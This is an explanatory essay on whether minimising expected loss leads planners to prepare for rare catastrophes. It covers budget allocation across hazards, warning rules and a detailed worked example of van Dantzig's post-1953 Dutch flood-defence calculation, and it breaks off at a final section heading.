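# Does minimising expected loss prepare for rare catastrophes when the probabilities are known?

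## The question and the ideas it needs

Minimising expected loss is a standard rule for choosing between options with uncertain outcomes. The rule is to multiply the probability of each possible failure by the loss it would cause, add up the products for each option, and pick the option with the smallest total. Actuaries price life insurance this way, and Chichilnisky and Eisenberger (2010) note in *Asteroids* that US law prescribes the same measure when Congress evaluates budget plans with uncertain outcomes.

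A town might face two hazards. In any given year, the common one has a probability of 0.1 and would cause a loss of 1,000, while the rare one has a probability of one in a million and would cause a loss of 100 million. Each has an expected annual loss of 100, so anyone who minimises expected loss counts them as equal. Yet over a century, the town would expect to suffer the common hazard about ten times and would have roughly a one-in-10,000 chance of ever suffering the rare one.

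Many people balk at that equality. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which estimated the danger from accidents at American nuclear plants, compared an accident that happens every year and kills one person with an accident that happens once in 10,000 years and kills 10,000. Both average one death a year, but the study observed that society generally views the single large accident less favourably. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) called the formula "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare scenario that does great damage with a frequent one that does little. They preferred to describe a risk with a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much damage.

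That is a fair complaint about description. But anyone deciding where to spend money needs a way to rank the options, and expected loss provides one. The practical worry is whether someone who ranks options this way, using the right probabilities, will prepare for rare catastrophes.

### Events, losses and effort

An event is one way things could turn out. A probability distribution gives every possible event a probability; no two of the events can happen together, and the probabilities add up to 1. If the two hazards never strike in the same year (a simplification), the distribution has three lines:

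| Event | Probability p | Loss L | Weight pL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common hazard strikes | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Rare hazard strikes | 0.000001 | 100,000,000 | 100 |
| Neither strikes | 0.899999 | 0 | 0 |

The loss L measures how bad an event is, in money, deaths or any other unit that can be added. Expected loss is the sum of the last column, here 200. (Where losses vary continuously, as flood damage does, an integral replaces the sum.) The actual loss in any one year is 0, 1,000 or 100 million, so it never equals the expected loss.

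Effort means any limited resource r, such as money, building material or the capacity of a statistical model, that lowers the probability of a loss or its size. Better wiring makes a fire less likely, and a second staircase makes it less deadly. The weight of an event, w = pL, is the expected loss from it when nobody spends effort on it. A rare catastrophe is an event with very small p and very large L. Chichilnisky (2000), in *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks*, adds that the losses are typically irreversible. Irreversibility may make L much larger, but it matters to someone minimising expected loss only through L.

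Whether a catastrophe's probability p is "very small" depends on the period it covers. Chichilnisky and Eisenberger estimate that asteroid impacts large enough to cause mass extinction occur once every 100 million years on average. At that rate, the probability of such an impact is close to zero over one human lifetime but close to one over the remaining life of the planet.

The loss figures also reflect a value judgement. Minimising expected loss is risk-neutral, so only the average counts. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) explains that the expected value is insensitive to possible high values as long as low ones offset them. A risk-averse person, by contrast, considers one large loss worse than many small ones with the same total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) illustrates the difference with a choice between a 1-in-1,000 chance that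 one person dies and a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, respectively. If every death counts the same, minimising expected loss means choosing the second option. Critics object that this rules out a common and reasonable kind of caution about large disasters.

Entering a larger L for the disaster builds in that caution. In this example, the choice would change only if the fifty deaths counted as more than a hundred separate deaths. The judgement has to come before the multiplication, because once L is set, the optimiser (the person, agency or program doing the minimising) has no further reason to give large losses extra weight.

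### Three questions that people run together

"Does the optimiser prepare for the rare event?" has three possible meanings, and their answers can differ. It can mean whether the event gets any effort at all, what share of the effort it gets, or how bad the event still is after optimisation.

Suppose a town has 100 units of effort and spends 40 of them on the rare hazard, halving its probability to one in two million. The hazard plainly gets some effort, and its share is 40 per cent. But if it strikes, it still costs 100 million, exactly as before. Now suppose the same 40 units had gone into halving the damage instead. The expected loss from the hazard would again be 50, and a strike would cost 50 million. Expected loss does not separate these two plans, while the people living through the strike certainly would. So "how bad is it still?" needs two numbers for an answer: the expected loss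 that remains, and the loss if the event happens anyway. (The 40 units are invented. The best division depends on how much each further unit of effort would reduce each expected loss.)

Chichilnisky and Eisenberger's asteroid paper runs together two of the questions: what share of resources a risk should get, and whether to act on it at all. They put the expected loss from an asteroid that causes human extinction at between $500 million and $92 billion, against $890 billion to $9.7 trillion for global warming. In the body of the paper, they infer that someone going by expected values would not rank asteroid defence high among policy priorities, which is a claim about share. In the abstract, they make the stronger claim that the expected values "suggest that no action will be taken to avoid extinction", which does not follow from a low rank. Even at the bottom of their range, a $10 million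 programme that removed 5 per cent of the $500 million expected loss would save $25 million on average, more than its cost. Whether such a programme exists depends on what telescopes and rockets can do, not on the expected loss from global warming.

People and institutions sometimes make no effort to prepare for a rare event. Jackson and Kunreuther (1981), in *Low Probability Events and Determining Acceptable Risk*, cite field and laboratory evidence that people often take no precautions once they judge a probability to be below some threshold, even when the loss would be catastrophic. They describe American nuclear regulators doing something similar. Once satisfied with a plant's emergency cooling system, the regulators stopped testing the design against core overheating. Both practices depart from minimising expected loss, which has no cut-off below which p is treated as zero. A probability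 of one in a million is still multiplied by the loss L and included in the sum, although this doesn't guarantee that the event will receive any effort.

### What a known distribution grants

When the distribution is known, the optimiser has the true probability of every event. Decision theorists call this deciding "under risk", as opposed to "under uncertainty", where some or all of the probabilities are unknown. Knowing every probability is a strong assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the only clear-cut cases seem to be textbook ones with dice or coins known to be fair, and treating a real decision as one under risk is a simplification, though often a very useful one.

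Assuming that the probabilities are known also assumes that the list of scenarios is complete. Kaplan and Garrick respond to critics of the *Reactor Safety Study* who objected that any analysis lists finitely many scenarios, and that the ones to worry about are those nobody thought of. They add a category called "other" and estimate its probability from the evidence, including the evidence that nothing in that category has happened yet. An optimiser with a known distribution doesn't need this category, because no scenario is missing from the list.

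Assuming that the probabilities are known also means assuming that they are correct, which experts usually can't guarantee. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. The fear was that collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical speck of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists used the observed rate of supernovae to argue that the probability was below 2 × 10⁻⁸ over the collider's ten-year run, and described this as a safe bound. Kent multiplied it by the Earth's population, then about six billion, and found that it still allowed up to 120 expected deaths. He also stressed that the figure was an upper bound. The true probability could have been far smaller, and there were separate theoretical reasons to think so. The bound alone therefore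 places the expected deaths only somewhere between zero and 120, whereas a known distribution would include the probability p needed to calculate them.

The probability of an event can be known even if the event has never been observed. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study, low-probability events have generally never occurred, but analysts can sometimes calculate their probabilities by breaking them into familiar steps. The study's example is fifty heads in a row from a fair coin. Each toss has a one-half chance of heads, so the probability of the run is one half to the fiftieth power, or about one in a quadrillion.

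Expected loss can be hard to calculate even when the probabilities are known. If every event is listed, finding the expected loss of a plan is just addition. But a distribution can also be a short rule that covers a vast or infinite number of events. Buchheim (2026), in *On the complexity of two-stage stochastic linear optimization with small second stage*, studies problems in which a planner makes some decisions now and the rest after learning a random quantity. A computer can solve these problems efficiently when the input lists every outcome. But they are #P-hard even with one of the simplest continuous distributions, where the random quantity is a single number equally likely to fall anywhere in an interval. This means they are at least as hard as a large family of counting problems for which nobody has a fast general method. Hanasusanto, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *A Comment on "Computational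 Complexity of Stochastic Programming Problems"*, proved that with several independent random quantities of this kind, even finding an approximate answer is #P-hard if the required accuracy is high enough. These are worst-case results, and many practical problems are much easier.

The usual way round a hard sum is to simulate: draw events at random from the distribution and average the losses. Here rare catastrophes cause special trouble. In 100,000 simulated years there is about a 90 per cent chance that the rare hazard never strikes, in which case the simulation puts its expected loss at zero. Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, give the standard formula for how many draws are enough. To estimate a probability p to within a fraction ε of its true value, with a chance of at most α of missing, it suffices to take

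n = (1 − p) / (p ε² α)

draws. For an error of 10 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of missing, that is 18,000 draws for the common hazard and about 2 billion for the rare one. The formula is cautious, but a sharper approximation still asks for nearly 400 million.

Importance sampling can greatly cut the number of draws needed. The analyst draws rare events more often than they occur and corrects each draw by the ratio of the true to the artificial probability. If the rare hazard comes up in half of the simulated years, each strike counts for only two millionths of its loss. This works well for a fixed plan, but choosing the best plan is harder because a good sampling scheme depends on the plan, which is not yet known. Lam and Meesena show that stochastic gradient descent, a common search method that improves a plan by small steps based on random draws, can stall even with well-designed sampling.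 In one of their tests, small steps made hardly any progress, and somewhat larger ones overshot the solution and then returned slowly. Starting from a plan that was already very safe fixed this.

An optimiser that stalls has failed to find the minimum expected loss. A different objection, more interesting for decision theory, is that even the choice that minimises expected loss prepares too little for rare catastrophes.

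### Three limits called convergence

Arguments over that charge often appeal to what happens "in the limit", or to "convergence", and the words cover three different things:

- The probability of the catastrophe shrinks towards zero.
- The same gamble is repeated many times.
- A learner sees more and more samples from the distribution.

Each supports a different conclusion. The shrinking probability is relevant to whether sufficiently rare events stop affecting the choice between two options. Chichilnisky's claim that expected utility is "insensitive to small-probability events" addresses this question. Her proof assumes a bounded loss, meaning one that cannot exceed some fixed number.

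Some arguments for caring about the average rely on repetition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists long-run arguments as one of two main types of argument for expected utility theory. Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* sets out a version against risk aversion, in which each decision is one in a very long sequence, so by the law of large numbers a risk-averse theory gives nearly the same practical advice as a risk-neutral one.

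More samples can help a learner that starts without the probabilities find a policy close to the best available. Even a proof that the learner will find such a policy may not show how many samples it needs, as Lam and Meesena point out for earlier results on rare events. An optimiser with a known distribution has no probabilities to learn, so the proof would not show how much effort the best policy devotes to preparing for the catastrophe.

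## How a fixed budget is divided between common and rare failures

When the distribution is known, a short calculation often gives the best division of effort. Its inputs are the weight of each event and how quickly effort reduces the loss.

Suppose a town has R units of effort in total and spends r₁ on its first hazard, r₂ on its second, and so on. The amounts cannot be negative and must add up to R. If each unit works against one hazard only, the expected loss that remains is

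w₁f₁(r₁) + w₂f₂(r₂) + …

where f(r) is the fraction of a hazard's expected loss that is left after r units. It normally starts at 1 and falls as r grows.

Now suppose the last unit spent on one hazard lowers the expected loss by 3, while one more unit on another would lower it by 5. Moving a unit across lowers the total by 2, so the town can do better. It can keep making such swaps until the last unit brings the same reduction, λ, wherever the town spends anything. The exception is a hazard whose first unit would bring less than λ. It gets nothing, and there is no effort there to take away. In symbols, with f′ for the slope of f:

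−w f′(r) = λ if r is above zero, and −w f′(0) ≤ λ if r is zero.

If each further unit spent on a hazard achieves less than the one before, any division that meets this condition is the best one.

The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for optimising under a constraint. Suppose each hazard has its own official, who takes units of effort as long as each one lowers the expected loss by at least λ. The mayor raises λ if the officials take more than R units in total, and lowers it if they take fewer. When the total is R, the town has the best division, even though each official considered only one hazard. A little extra effort would then lower the expected loss by λ per unit. If a town can raise as much money as it likes and measures both effort and losses in pounds, its λ is 1, because it keeps spending until the last pound lowers the expected loss by a pound.

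Probability affects this calculation only through the weight w = pL. The common and rare hazards from the first example both have a weight of 100, so if effort works equally well against them, they get equal shares of the budget, even though one is 100,000 times rarer.

If the rare hazard cost 100,000 instead of 100 million, its weight would drop to 0.1. How much the town should spend on it would then depend on the shape of f.

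### Four ways in which effort can reduce a loss

| Effort curve | Expected loss left after r units | Best effort for weight w |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | w·exp(−r) | ln(w/λ), or zero if w is below λ |
| Inverse | w/r | √(w/λ) |
| Square-root | w(1 − √r), for r up to 1 | (w/2λ)², but never more than 1 |
| All or nothing | w, or zero once the town has spent c units | c if w exceeds λc, otherwise zero |

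With the exponential curve, each unit of effort removes about 63 per cent of the remaining loss. Adding height to a sea dike works roughly like this. Every hazard that gets any effort ends with the same expected loss, λ, and a hazard that starts below λ gets none.

For weights of 100 and 0.1, the first ln 1,000 = 6.91 units all go to the common hazard, because a unit spent on the rare hazard does less good until the common hazard's expected loss has fallen from 100 to 0.1. With a budget of 5, the rare hazard gets nothing. With a budget of 10, the town splits the remaining 3.09 units equally, so the common hazard gets 8.45 units and the rare one gets 1.55. The total expected loss is then 0.043, compared with 0.105 if the town had ignored the rare hazard. Every further unit is also split equally, so the rare hazard's share depends on the size of the budget, rising from about 15 per cent at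 R = 10 to 47 per cent at R = 100.

The mathematics of dividing a fixed budget comes from naval search. *The Optimum Distribution of Effort* (Koopman, 1953) examines how to divide a limited amount of effort between two related tasks. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) describes the original model, which Koopman wrote up for the US Navy in 1946. A submarine or a downed pilot is in one of two regions. The searcher knows the probability for each region and can sail a fixed distance. Failing to find the target corresponds to the loss.

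The exponential curve follows from assuming that the ship wanders at random. Its track then consists of many short, independent legs, each with a small chance of passing close enough to the target. The chance that every leg misses is a product of many numbers slightly below 1, which is close to exp(−z), where z is the area swept divided by the area of the region. Returns diminish because the ship keeps crossing water it has already searched. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) describes the curve as fairly realistic for many military searches but as having definite drawbacks in other uses. Engler gives oil prospecting as an example.

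The effort being divided can also be attention, as in *Inattention to Rare Events* (Máckowiak and Wiederholt, 2011). In its model, people plan what to do in normal times and in a rare event. They know both probabilities but can process only a limited amount of information, measured in bits. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Each bit used on a plan divides its expected squared error by four, and the loss is proportional to that squared error. This is the same exponential curve as before, with bits in place of effort, and it has the same cut-off. If the rare event has a thousandth of the weight of normal times, people who can process fewer than about five bits use none of them to plan for it.

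Máckowiak and Wiederholt apply the model to the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. After the power failed, the staff had to vent a reactor, but the emergency manual had no instructions for doing so without electricity. This is consistent with zero planning effort, but it is weak evidence that the company had weighed the odds and reached the cut-off. The paper also offers a second explanation, limited liability, which caps the loss that the owners bear. People who have prepared less for the rare event make larger mistakes in it and reach the cap more often, so more of the benefit of better planning would go to others. In the model, even a cap that is equally generous in the common and rare situations shifts attention away from the rare one. The owners are minimising their own expected loss, which excludes much of the public's loss.

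The inverse curve gives hazards with little weight a larger share of the budget. Doubling the effort halves the loss, and the best effort is proportional to the square root of the weight. Models of firebreaks use curves of the same family. The common hazard weighs 1,000 times as much as the rare one and gets about 32 times the effort, so the rare hazard gets about 3 per cent of the budget, whatever the size of the budget.

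Under the curve w/r, where w is the expected loss after one unit of effort, every hazard gets some effort, however small its w. This happens only because the formula makes the expected loss infinite when r is zero. Replacing w/r with w/(1 + r) makes that loss finite. The two curves are almost the same when r is large, so it would be hard to tell them apart using data on well-protected hazards. With the new curve, however, the best effort is √(w/λ) − 1, and the rare hazard gets nothing until the budget passes 30.6 units.

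The square-root curve starts at a finite loss but falls infinitely steeply at first. A hundredth of a unit removes a tenth of the loss, and a ten-thousandth removes a hundredth. Every hazard therefore gets some of the budget, but the amount depends on the square of its weight, so light hazards get very little. With a budget of one unit, the rare hazard gets about a millionth of a unit, which lowers its expected loss by 0.1%. An optimiser can therefore spend something on every hazard and still barely reduce the expected loss from most of them. Once the common hazard has received a full unit, its loss is zero and the rest of the budget goes to the rare hazard. Two units are enough to eliminate both losses.

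Some precautions work only when complete. A second staircase, for example, is useless unless it reaches the ground. If c units of effort remove the whole loss and anything less achieves nothing, the precaution is worth taking when w exceeds λc. Where effort is money and λ is 1, the condition is that w exceeds c. If each precaution cost 1, the town would buy protection against the common hazard and none against the rare one.

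A strict budget makes such choices harder because it can leave money unspent. Suppose the town has 10 units. One precaution costs 6 and removes an expected loss of 100, while two others cost 5 each and remove 70 each. The first removes the most per unit, but buying it leaves 4 units, too few to buy either of the others. Buying the other two instead removes 140. No value of λ selects that pair, so the town has to compare combinations of precautions.

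### Where the cut-off comes from

These examples differ in what the first unit of effort achieves. Let k be the initial rate at which effort reduces a hazard's expected loss, w = pL, as a fraction of w per unit of effort. The first small amount of effort then lowers expected loss at a rate of kw. If k is finite and returns diminish, the hazard gets no effort whenever kw ≤ λ, or equivalently p ≤ λ/(kL).

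If losses also have an upper limit M, and k is the same for every event, then any event with a probability below λ/(kM) gets no effort. With k = 1, λ = 0.1 and M = 100 million, the cut-off is one in a billion. Without the limit, there is no cut-off, because however rare an event is, its loss could be large enough to deserve effort.

This threshold differs from the ones Jackson and Kunreuther reported, where people stop taking precautions once a probability seems low enough. The optimiser's threshold depends on the size of the loss and falls as the budget grows, so a town that becomes richer should start preparing for events it used to ignore, even if their probabilities haven't changed.

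The cut-off also depends on k, which can differ between hazards. In the search model that Engler describes, a given length of track covers more of a small region than of a large one, so the cut-off applies to the probability divided by the area. Suppose the target has a 90 per cent chance of being in a region of 900 square kilometres and a 10 per cent chance of being in one of 10 square kilometres. The search should start in the less likely region, because each square kilometre there is ten times as likely to contain the target. Similarly, a cheap and effective remedy can justify effort against an event that would otherwise fall below the cut-off.

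Economists sometimes rule out the cut-off by assumption. In *The Problem of the Uninsured*, a study of American health insurance, Ehrlich and Yin (2012) assume that the first dollar spent on avoiding an illness, or on making it less costly, is infinitely productive. It follows, as they conclude, that people will always take some precautions. Whether this applies to catastrophes depends on what the first dollar can buy, and the first dollar spent on a rocket to deflect asteroids does nothing to reduce the risk.

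### Acting on a warning

Weather forecasters call the all-or-nothing rule the cost-loss rule. If protection costs C and prevents a loss of L that would otherwise occur with probability p, it saves money on average when p exceeds C/L.

*The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) uses freezing days as an example. It freezes on one day in 30, a freeze without protection costs 1, and protection costs 0.1 a day. Without a forecast, the best policy is never to protect, because that costs 1 on average over 30 days, while protecting every day costs 3.

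A forecast helps if its warnings pick out days when the probability of a freeze is above 1/10, compared with 1/30 overall. This requires the share of freezing days that get a warning to be more than 3.2 times the share of other days that get one. If only one day in 3,000 froze, the ratio would have to be more than 333.

In Stephenson's example, the forecaster can choose how readily to issue warnings, but the odds of a warning are always ten times as high on freezing days as on other days. Expected loss is lowest when the forecaster gives false alarms on 8 per cent of the days that don't freeze and catches about 48 per cent of those that do. When freezes are rarer, his formula gives a lower best false alarm rate, which reaches zero at one freezing day in 91. If freezes are rarer than that, someone minimising expected loss would ignore this forecaster. Even the most selective warnings only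 multiply the odds of a freeze by ten, so this is another case in which the first unit of effort has only a limited effect.

Stephenson also finds that as events become vanishingly rare, useful warnings must become much rarer than the events themselves, so most events would come without one. This result assumes that the loss has a finite upper bound, so C/L cannot shrink to zero along with p, and that forecasts typically get worse for more extreme events, until they catch almost none of them. A perfect forecaster would issue one warning per event, and acting on it would be worthwhile however rare the events were.

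The best warning policy changes if the aim is to avoid very bad months. Stephenson looks at the loss that only one month in a hundred exceeds. This loss is lowest when there are false alarms on 23 per cent of the days that don't freeze and the warnings catch about 75 per cent of freezes. The extra false alarms raise the average cost, so a policy chosen only to minimise expected loss would not include them.

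### Preventing the event or limiting the damage

The reasoning so far applies whether effort makes an event less likely or less harmful. In 1972, the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker called effort that lowers the probability of a loss "self-protection" and effort that lowers its size "self-insurance". In Ehrlich and Yin's medical examples, exercise is self-protection, while monitoring that catches a serious illness early is self-insurance.

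If x units go into prevention and y into limiting damage, the expected loss is p(x)L(y), where p is the probability of the failure and L is the loss if it happens. At the best division, the last unit of each reduces the expected loss equally, so the last unit of prevention lowers p by the same percentage as the last unit of damage limitation lowers L.

Reducing a hazard's probability makes reducing its damage less valuable, and vice versa. For a hazard with a weight of 100, halving the probability lowers the expected loss by 50, and then halving the damage lowers it by only another 25. If both kinds of effort follow the exponential curve, the expected loss is w·exp(−x − y), which depends only on the total x + y, so every division of that total is equally good.

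Ehrlich and Yin show that risk aversion favours limiting damage over preventing it. A risk-averse person spends on limiting damage until the last dollar reduces the size of the damage by a smaller percentage than the last dollar spent on prevention reduces its probability. Limiting damage also makes the outcome less variable, and a risk-averse person will pay extra for that.

Ehrlich and Becker's model includes ordinary insurance as a third option. Gill and Ilahi (2000), in *Economic Insecurity, Individual Behavior and Social Policy*, infer from the model that people are more likely to prefer insurance for rare losses, because its price falls as the loss becomes rarer. By contrast, a grain store built in case the crop fails costs the same however rare failures are.

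This preference depends on risk aversion. A fair premium equals the expected payout, so insurance bought at that price leaves the buyer's expected loss unchanged. A real premium also has to cover the insurer's costs, so it increases the expected loss. Someone who only minimises expected loss therefore has no reason to buy insurance. Insurance also doesn't reduce the physical damage, since the farmer whose crop fails receives money but no grain.

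### Precautions that cover many hazards

A trained emergency crew, a store of food or a back-up generator can help in dozens of different disasters. The town values such a precaution by adding up the reductions in expected loss across all of those disasters, and the total can justify preparing for some that would get no funding on their own.

Suppose the town faces the common hazard, with a weight of 100, and a thousand rare hazards with a weight of 0.1 each. Effort follows the exponential curve and the budget is 5 units. If every rare hazard needs its own remedy, the town should spend all 5 units on the common hazard. If a single remedy works against all the rare ones, their combined weight is 100, and the town should spend 2.5 units on that remedy.

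For the same reason, an analyst cannot make a danger negligible by dividing it into parts. They could split a flood into a thousand scenarios with slightly different water levels, each with a very small expected loss. But a dike holds back every flood below its crest, so the town should compare the dike's cost with the total expected loss from all those floods.

Spending to prevent a common hazard can also protect against a rare one. When the two hazards needed separate remedies, the town's budget of 10 left an expected loss of 0.021 from the rare hazard. If the same 10 units worked fully against both, that figure would be about 0.000005, even though the rare hazard would account for only a thousandth of the expected loss that justified the spending.

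Planning for normal times helps much less in a rare event when the right actions for the two overlap only partly. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt model this overlap as a correlation between the right actions. In their numerical example, the rare event has a probability of 1 in 100. With no correlation, people reduce the expected squared error of their plan for normal times by 99 per cent and that of their plan for the rare event by 1 per cent. With some correlation, thinking about normal times also improves the plan for the rare event, but the improvement grows with the square of the correlation. If people studied only normal times, and still reduced the error there by 99 per cent, a correlation of 0.5 would remove about a quarter of the expected squared error in the rare event, and a correlation of 0.9 would remove 80 per cent.

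## A worked case of preparing for a one-in-125,000-year flood

On 1 February 1953, a North Sea storm broke the dikes of the south-western Netherlands in 67 places. More than 1,800 people died. *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* puts the economic loss at about a tenth of the country's GDP. The government appointed a group of engineers, the Delta Committee, to prevent a repeat.

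Dutch engineers had traditionally built dikes just high enough to hold back the highest flood on record, so they made no preparation for a higher one. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956), the mathematician David van Dantzig proposed instead to minimise the sum of building costs and expected losses from all future floods.

### The calculation

Van Dantzig needed the probability that the sea would rise above any given height in a given year. In 1939, the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder had plotted fifty years of high tides at Hook of Holland, near Rotterdam, on logarithmic paper and found that they lay very close to a straight line. That means the probability falls exponentially with height:

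p(h) = exp(−(h − A)/B)

Here A is the level at which the formula gives a probability of 1, and B sets how quickly the probability falls above it. TU Delft's *Optimization Example* lists the values that the Delta Committee used for South Holland as A = 1.96 m and B = 0.33 m. With these values, each 23 cm increase in the level halves the probability, and each 76 cm increase divides it by ten. The probability never reaches zero, and van Dantzig remarked that this made the words "flood prevention" in his title somewhat misleading.

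He assumed that a flood does no damage if the water stays below the top of the dike and destroys everything behind it if the water rises higher. The committee put that total loss, L, at 24.2 billion guilders. The expected loss per year is then p(h)L.

Future losses count for less than present ones because money set aside today earns interest. But the wealth behind the dike grows, so a later flood destroys more. Van Dantzig accounted for both effects by subtracting the growth rate from the interest rate. The committee put this difference, δ, at 0.015 a year. The discounted expected losses over an unlimited future then add up to p(h)L/δ.

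If a project has a fixed cost F and each metre of dike costs m, raising the dike from h₀ to h costs, in total,

F + m(h − h₀) + p(h)L/δ

One more metre costs m. It also lowers the flood probability at a rate of p/B per metre, which saves pL/(Bδ). At the best height the two are equal, as in any division of effort where the last guilder lowers the expected loss by a guilder. Rearranging gives the best flood probability:

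p = mBδ/L

With m = 40.1 million guilders, this is 40.1 million × 0.33 × 0.015 / 24.2 billion, or about 8 in a million per year, which is one flood in 125,000 years. The matching height is 5.83 m. Minimising expected loss therefore means preparing for a flood about 2,500 times rarer than the rarest one expected in fifty years of records.

The fixed cost and the starting height do not appear in the formula for p. They only affect whether the project is worth starting, so TU Delft's *Economic Optimization* recommends checking separately that the benefits exceed the costs. Here they far exceed them. At the committee's starting height of 3.25 m, the formula gives a flood about every 50 years and discounted losses of some 32 billion guilders. Raising the dike to 5.83 m costs 214 million guilders, including a fixed cost of 110 million.

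The same figures give the cost of aiming for other levels of safety, in millions of guilders:

| Flood probability per year | Height | Building cost | Discounted expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.24 m | 149.7 | 1,613.3 | 1,763.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.00 m | 180.2 | 161.3 | 341.5 |
| 1 in 125,000 | 5.83 m | 213.6 | 12.9 | 226.5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.52 m | 241.1 | 1.6 | 242.7 |

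### Why extreme safety is cheap here

Each tenfold reduction in the flood probability requires another 76 cm of dike height and costs about 30 million guilders, so going from one in 100,000 to one in a million costs the same as going from one in 100 to one in 1,000. This follows from assuming that the flood probability falls exponentially with dike height and that every extra centimetre costs the same. Higher dikes need a broader base, so the cost eventually curves upwards, but van Dantzig found it very nearly linear over the range of heights that mattered for Central Holland.

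For the same reason, the best height hardly depends on the size of the loss. If L doubles, adding 24.2 billion guilders of possible damage, the best flood probability halves, which takes only 23 cm more dike and costs about 9 million guilders. A loss a thousand times larger would add 2.28 m to the best height. In every case, the remaining discounted expected loss is about 13 million guilders, the cost of building 33 cm of dike.

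This made one of van Dantzig's hardest questions, how much to add to L for human lives, less important than it looked. He found that any sum per life that seemed acceptable as a general norm would raise the dikes by a barely perceptible amount, and he thought it made no sense to add a centimetre for the lives lost. He multiplied the material damage by two to cover both lives and the disorganisation that a flood brings, and said that the authorities, not scientists, should choose this factor.

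He also had doubts about the criterion. Expected loss ignores how widely the losses vary, and there might be too few comparable risks for an average to be a suitable basis for a public decision. He kept it mainly for simplicity. With these figures, though, even considerable risk aversion would require only a slightly higher dike. Someone who considered the flood ten times as bad as its cost in guilders would want another 76 cm.

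### What the rest of the curve contributes

The exponential formula is convenient, but the general condition for the best height doesn't need it. For any smooth curve p(h), the condition is

m = −p′(h)L/δ

where −p′(h) is the steepness of the curve at the top of the dike. An extra centimetre stops only the floods that would have peaked within that centimetre. Lower floods were already held back, and higher ones still come over. Van Dantzig drew the practical conclusion that his method needs log p(h) to be roughly straight only over a short stretch near the chosen height, so that anyone with a better curve can use the local slope of that curve instead.

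However, the condition can hold at a height that does not minimise total cost. Suppose that, besides the ordinary storms, there were a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a freak storm that raised the sea to exactly 8 m. The slope at 5.83 m would be the same as before, so the condition would still hold there. But the freak storm would add 161 million guilders of discounted expected loss, and raising the dike to 8 m would prevent that loss for 87 million. An optimiser would find the higher dike if it compared the total cost at every height, but not if it stopped at the first height where the slopes match.

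A heavier tail, meaning a probability that falls more slowly at great heights, changes the answer more smoothly. If the probability follows the committee's curve up to the one-in-100 flood, at 3.48 m, and above that falls as a power of the height, with the same slope at the join, the best dike is 6.44 m high. Its flood probability is about 15 in a million instead of 8. The country spends more and ends up less safe, because each further tenfold reduction in flood probability requires a dike 24 per cent higher. Doubling the loss would raise the best dike by 40 cm instead of 23. If the tail were much heavier, with the probability falling only as the inverse square of the height, a loss a thousand times larger would require a dike ten times as high.

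Van Dantzig had some evidence that extreme floods were more likely than the straight line implied, and some that they were less likely. The highest floods on record tended to be higher than the line predicted, which suggested that they came from a different type of storm. When his colleagues analysed storms that had followed similar paths, the extra height needed to halve the probability rose from 21 to 25 cm. But friction should make extremely high water rarer than the line implies. There were no reliable data from before 1888 to settle the matter, so the "known" distribution was an extrapolation.

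### What van Dantzig recommended and what the law required

Van Dantzig did not trust his constants either, so he minimised the cost using the least favourable value of each that he considered realistic. This gave a height of 6.73 m. He called this combination rather pessimistic and wrote that several reasonable combinations gave roughly 6.00 m. At his price of 42 million guilders a metre, the difference came to about 31 million guilders.

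The politicians chose a lower design level for Hook of Holland, 5.00 m, which became law in 1958 and corresponds to a probability of 1 in 10,000 per year. By the committee's figures, this saved 33 million guilders in construction but added 148 million in expected loss. According to *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam, 2006), van Dantzig's final report expressed great disappointment.

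The argument for the lower standard was the Delta Committee's guess that a dike would usually survive water somewhat above its design level, making real floods 12.5 times rarer than the design level implied. If that were right, the legal standard of one in 10,000 would have meant a flood probability of one in 125,000, exactly the optimum van Dantzig had calculated, but later evidence went against the guess.

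Eijgenraam also found a mistake in how van Dantzig treated economic growth. In van Dantzig's plan, the first heightening allowed for all future growth in wealth, and the later ones, every 75 years, only made up for the slow sinking of the dikes relative to the sea. But repeating his calculation at the second heightening would give a higher dike than the plan provided, because by then there would be more wealth to protect.

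Eijgenraam showed that if growth rates and building costs stay constant, the best plan keeps the expected yearly loss, rather than the flood probability, within a fixed band. The expected loss increases as the sea rises and the country gets richer. When it reaches the top of the band, the dike should be raised far enough to bring it back to the bottom. Since L, the loss from a flood, has grown in the meantime, the flood probability must be lower after each raising than after the last. The band has some width because every project has fixed costs, so frequent small raisings would be wasteful.

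With van Dantzig's pessimistic figures, the correction reduces the first heightening only slightly, from 2.44 to 2.36 m, but increases the later ones from 75 cm to 1.29 m. Eijgenraam then recalculated using what had actually happened since 1953. The economy had grown by about 3.8 per cent a year instead of the assumed 2, while the sea had risen at 22 cm a century instead of a metre. These two errors almost cancelled out. The best first heightening came to 2.33 m, so the pessimistic case had been about right, although partly by luck.

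Van Dantzig's own formula does not work with the real figures. With interest at 4 per cent and growth at 3.8 per cent, δ is only 0.002, and as δ approaches zero the optimal dike height given by the formula becomes infinite. Eijgenraam's version avoids this because it includes later generations raising the dike again.

The dependence on L is still weak after the correction. In Eijgenraam's calculation for a low-lying area near Rotterdam, increasing the damage by half adds only 6 cm to the first heightening. He also advised investing earlier than the calculation indicates, since building too little is likely to cost more than building too much. The table above shows the same asymmetry. A dike eight times safer than the optimum costs 16 million guilders more in total, while one 12.5 times less safe costs 115 million more.

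### Dikes that fail before the water reaches the top

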